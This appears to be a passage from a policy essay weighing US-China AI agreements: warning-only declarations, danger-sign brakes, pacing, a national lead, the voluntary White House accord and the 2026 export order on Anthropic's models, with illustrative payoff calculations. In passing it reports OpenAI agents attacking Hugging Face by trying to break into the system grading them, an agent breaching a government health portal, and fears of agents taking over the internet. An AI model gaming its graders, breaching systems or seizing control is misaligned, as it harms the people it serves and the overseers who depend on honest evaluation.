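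The Iran deal was a political commitment that the Senate never approved. Senate approval would make an AI treaty part of American law, but it might not stop a president from leaving. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court declined to decide the case. Presidents have since withdrawn from other treaties without asking the Senate.

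Trump's term ends in January 2029. If in early 2027 he signed the five-year agreement that Finke recommends, it would have about three years left when his successor took office. A new president might think the danger was exaggerated, or might want a stricter treaty. Congress could make leaving harder, as it did in 2023 with a law that bars a president from withdrawing from NATO without the support of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But senators who worried about being trapped in an AI treaty might then vote against it.

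Compliance would tend to fail in China through secret cheating by local officials or companies, and in the United States through open withdrawal after an election. Better inspection would help more with the cheating, while notice periods and rules on what a departing state does with its chips would help more with withdrawal.

### Would a serious incident change their minds?

The leaders' refusals have already been a poor guide to what they say next. In 57 days, Trump moved from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to promising joint guardrails. KJZZ notes that by then he was under pressure from growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Policy has changed much less. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened its limits on China's access to chips, and neither country has slowed down.

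The incidents of 2026 did not lead to a treaty either. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The United States and China had agreed to hold talks before the attack, so these incidents did not prompt them, though they may have made an incident channel seem more urgent. Kratsios rejected global controls two months after the attack.

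A far worse event might have more effect. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline within eight months and banned nuclear tests above ground within ten, but they did not limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, the Soviet Union, which had at first kept the accident secret, joined other states in adopting a convention on early notification. The convention requires a state to warn others about an accident that may affect them, but does not limit how many reactors a state may build.

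These cases suggest that after a serious AI incident, both governments would quickly accept stricter reporting requirements, and perhaps a ban on a particular dangerous practice. A cap on training would take longer, because they would have to give up more. Frightened governments can also turn against each other. The United States responded to the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people, partly by blaming China and giving notice that it would leave the World Health Organization.

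Much would depend on whose AI caused the harm. If an American company lost control of its own model and the damage reached both countries, each government would have a reason to restrain its developers. If a Chinese model crippled American hospitals, Washington might decide it needed better AI for its defence. Bessent already makes that argument. He calls Chinese models dangerous and says the best protection is for American laboratories to keep advancing.

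The refusals of 2026 are therefore good evidence that neither government would sign a compute cap soon, but they don't help much in predicting what either would sign after a disaster. How quickly they could act then would depend partly on work done beforehand. The negotiators of the 1986 convention, for example, could start from accident-reporting guidelines that the IAEA had published the year before Chernobyl, when few governments were interested in them.

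## Would weaker agreements, or none, serve cautious states better?

Since neither the United States nor China is likely to sign a compute cap soon, a cautious state may have to choose among weaker agreements and measures it can take alone. These require less of a rival and may achieve less, but the state may also lose less if the rival ignores them. That potential loss is one way to compare the options. In the earlier illustrative payoffs, which count a catastrophe as a loss of 100, a state that keeps to a cap while its rival races gets 14, instead of the 44 it would get by racing too.

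### Agreements that only give warning

War on the Rocks describes an agreement under which the United States and China could each train models of any size, provided they declared runs above a set amount of compute in advance and let the other side monitor them. By contrast, the incident channel the two countries set up in September 2026 would give warning only after something had gone wrong.

National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips, and could ask for access if the two did not match. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what its consequences would be.

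Two rival states both gain from declaring their AI projects if each loses more from being surprised than it gains from surprising the other. Suppose a state gains 4 by surprising its rival with a new model, but loses 10 when its rival surprises it, because it has to catch up in a hurry. If both keep their projects secret and each surprises the other once, each ends up with −6, whereas if both declare their projects, each ends up with zero.

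A leader that expects a lasting monopoly would refuse such an agreement. If surprising its rival would bring the leader 50 instead of 4, secrecy would be worth 40 even after subtracting the harm of being surprised itself. Its rival would welcome a warning, but by giving one the leader would give up the monopoly it expects. Some American officials seem to see the race this way. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

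If the rival breaks the agreement, the honest state loses fairly little. In the example, the rival's surprise lowers the honest state's payoff by 10, and the honest state gives up its own chance to gain 4, so it gets −10 instead of −6. The rival also learns something from the honest state's declarations. But the honest state has kept building AI, so it has not fallen behind as it might under a cap. It would lose more if it trusted the rival's declarations and cut back its own intelligence work. Better algorithms would also weaken the warning over time, as they would weaken a cap.

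### Agreed danger signs with prepared brakes

Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, proposes an agreement that would slow AI development only when it became dangerous. She thinks the United States and China will not agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, but that neither would benefit from losing control of a system that can copy itself or build its own successors.

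The two governments would agree on early warning signs and on what developers must slow or stop when the signs appear. The signs could include a rapid rise in the amount of research that AI does on AI by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. Wagman wants the restrictions to take effect before a model has a catastrophic ability, because by then it may be too late. She considers this more realistic than a permanent worldwide limit on the speed of AI development.

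Until a warning sign appears, the agreement requires a rival only to watch for it and report it, so a state loses almost nothing if the rival does this carelessly. After that, the agreement works much like a cap. A state that holds back its AI development while its rival continues could lose as much as it would under a treaty, at the time when AI is improving fastest and a delay of a few months matters most.

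Negotiators would also have to decide who must slow down when one of Wagman's signs appears. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents tried to break into the system that was grading them, looks like such a sign. If only the company concerned had to slow down, the leading company would usually have to do so first, and its rivals could catch up. If the rule applied to everyone, Chinese developers would have to slow down because of an American company's failure, which Beijing might find hard to accept.

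### Pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter calling on governments to do this. If several governments acted together, each would ask the others for the same restraint, whereas the United States acting alone would ask nothing of China and would rely on the American lead.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He hopes slowing down would gain a year or two to make models safer.

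He proposes three steps, which ask for different things:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This asks nothing of China. Anthropic promised to do it without waiting for other companies, and had begun by November.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This asks for restraint from commercial rivals, and governments would have to help because competition law may forbid some of it.
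- Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Only this step needs China's consent.

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He compares this limit to the cold war limits on long-range missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether the AI there is training its successor or answering ordinary questions. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, doubts in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that anyone can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

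If the United States slowed down without a treaty and China did not, the American lead would shrink gradually. If American officials saw Chinese models improving, they could speed up American development again without breaking a promise, although they might miss a model that China kept secret. A cautious state therefore risks less by slowing down this way than by keeping to a treaty while its rival cheats, but it also gains less time to make AI safe.

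In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits. He also rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress propose a more cautious version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would first define a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure even this would do more good than harm, so they look for preparations that would be worthwhile either way and rule out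 any that would systematically disadvantage more careful companies and countries.

Reporting laws are one such preparation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The United States would lose little by passing it even if China had no equivalent, and the reports would give Washington information to send through the incident channel.

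### Keeping a national lead

Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the American lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen Washington's negotiating position. Amodei wants to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation.

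The best argument for this policy is that it does not depend on promises. If China never agrees to slow down, the United States has given up nothing in the hope that it would. If China becomes willing to negotiate, a larger lead gives American negotiators more to offer and more time to detect cheating.

A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival or by speeding up, and the two approaches have different effects on safety. Suppose that at their present speeds the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and China in 31.

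| | United States arrives | China arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their present speed | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| The United States speeds up by a quarter | 19 months | 31 months | 12 months |
| China slows down by a quarter | 24 months | 41 months | 17 months |
| The United States speeds up and China keeps up by copying | 19 months | 26 months | 7 months |

If the United States speeds up, its lead grows by five months, but China still reaches dangerous models after 31 months. American researchers get more time to study nearly dangerous models before China has them, provided their government makes companies wait. If it doesn't, dangerous models arrive five months sooner. Chip controls that cut China's pace by a quarter would delay its arrival by ten months, and the United States could use that time to slow down too.

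Critics argue that seeking a lead speeds up the race. In the last row of the table, the United States ends up with the same lead and both countries have five months less to prepare. If fear of an American push led China to spend more, the effect could be similar to that of copying. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, compares this to the nuclear arms race, in which each side's efforts to protect itself made the other feel less secure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that its attempt to lead the industry towards safer practices also encourages its competitors to race.

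The New Indian Express applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's essay and finds the "Subversion" case, in which the leader slows down and the follower sprints to catch up. It says that in the model, this ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei's essay devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

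The newspaper also sees a tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. The United States can do both if chip controls slow China more than it slows itself. The objection that widening the lead speeds up the race therefore applies most to faster American development and less to chip controls, although China may still see the controls as hostile.

Amir prefers restraints that benefit a state whatever its rival does. His main example is a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, because a military whose machines can start a battle by themselves endangers itself first. Judged by what a state would lose, the rule does well, unless commanders fear that waiting for a human will leave them too slow against an enemy that does not wait. But it would not limit how capable AI becomes.

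### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee make sure that any problems found are fixed.

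The companies are free to ignore the voluntary accord, which has no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and sets no standards for the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates told The News International (*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026) that this does not make it enforceable.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government examines the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that companies "should" adopt the controls, so nobody could ever prove a breach. The only thing the signatories say they "will" do is meet regularly to work on standards. The former official adds that the pact leaves companies with the same commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead.

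In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf makes a similar objection to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. However, Amodei wants governments to make the evaluators compulsory for other companies, which would answer part of this objection.

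A company that followed the accord while its competitors ignored it would have to pay for the audits and might lose some speed. The United States would lose almost nothing to China, because the accord does not require anyone to slow down. The accord does well by this test mainly because it requires so little.

The accord could still lead to a firmer agreement. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) suggests starting with voluntary pledges and independent evaluation, then moving to binding rules and an international body to enforce them. It notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for taking extra care with a model, but that they have no common benchmark. The accord's regular meetings might produce one. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It should report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start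 of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but the force's stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead.

### When Washington stopped Anthropic's best models

The US government had shown in June 2026 that it could compel an AI company when it wanted to. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, according to Amir, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

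The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon that someone could get around Mythos 5's safeguards and use the model in ways that threatened national security. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, says this made the White House worry about China's access to the model. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation.

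Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, says the suspension lasted twenty days and that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too.

In the meantime, Anthropic's competitors could keep selling their models and Chinese companies could keep developing theirs. Anthropic also said that the flaw could already be reproduced in rival systems, so anyone who wanted to exploit it might have used those instead. Amir argues that this shows a halt achieves little when the same knowledge is available from others.

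The order probably reduced the American lead only slightly. At its recent pace, China would have closed less than a tenth of a seven-month gap even if all American AI development had stopped for twenty days. The order restricted only who could use two models, and Anthropic's other models remained available. It did not forbid training, although foreign researchers at Anthropic may have worked more slowly without their best tools.

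The case therefore supports the critics, because one-sided restraint did little about a danger that rival products shared. But it also supports the advocates on another point. A government restrained a leading company within a day, using laws it already had, so the lack of enforcement in the September accord was a political choice.

### The cost of having no agreement

Treaty advocates complain that critics judge a treaty against perfect compliance and ignore what would happen without one. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argues in Persuasion that even if a scientist discovered how to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without using the discovery. Safety measures that one country takes alone likewise do not stop others from going ahead without them.

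The illustrative payoffs can show how leaky a treaty could be and still be better than a race. With a catastrophe counted as a loss of 100, a cautious state gets 70 if both sides comply and 14 if its rival cheats throughout. Without a treaty, both race and it gets 44. If q is the chance that the rival complies, the treaty is the better choice when

70q + 14(1 − q) > 44,

which is true when q is above about 54 per cent. If the cautious state usually discovered cheating in time to recover half its loss, it would get 29 instead of 14 when its rival cheated, and the required chance would fall to about 37 per cent. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 600, a treaty with no such recovery would be worthwhile even if the rival had only a 7 per cent chance of complying. At 1,000, the cautious state would be better off with the treaty even if it was certain that its rival would cheat.

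These thresholds are lower than those for a state deciding whether to hold back when its rival's choice is already fixed, because here the state's own refusal leads both to race. In the earlier calculation, with a catastrophe counted as 600, a state needed to be 50 per cent confident in its rival, but the same state needs much less confidence here.

A treaty that states sometimes break could also make a catastrophe much less likely. In the illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both states race, 5 per cent if only one does, and zero if neither does. If the rival cheated under 40 per cent of such treaties, the average chance would be 2 per cent. A secret project might take fewer precautions than an open one, because fewer people could criticise it. But its chance of causing a catastrophe would have to reach 25 per cent for the treaty to be as dangerous as the race.

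Critics can reply that a cautious state has alternatives to both a treaty and an unrestrained race, such as pacing, chip controls and an American lead. If these together gave it 55 instead of the race's 44, it would need to be about 73 per cent confident that its rival would comply before a treaty became the better choice. A treaty could also delay AI's benefits even if everyone obeyed it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and someone who agrees will put a lower value on mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 50 instead of 70, the treaty would beat the race only if the chance of compliance was above 83 per cent. Under these assumptions, and with a catastrophe counted as only 100, the critics' preference for weaker measures is quite reasonable.

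Choosing weaker measures is harder to defend if they fail and a government turns to a treaty only afterwards. Miotti warns that within a few years dangerous AI could be so cheap to build that nobody could monitor it, and terrorists might be able to build it. A government that chooses pacing or a national lead for now could reduce this risk by also developing ways to verify a treaty, as Fist and colleagues recommend. The government would not have to trust China or slow its own companies to do this work, which would make a cap easier to check if both governments later wanted one.
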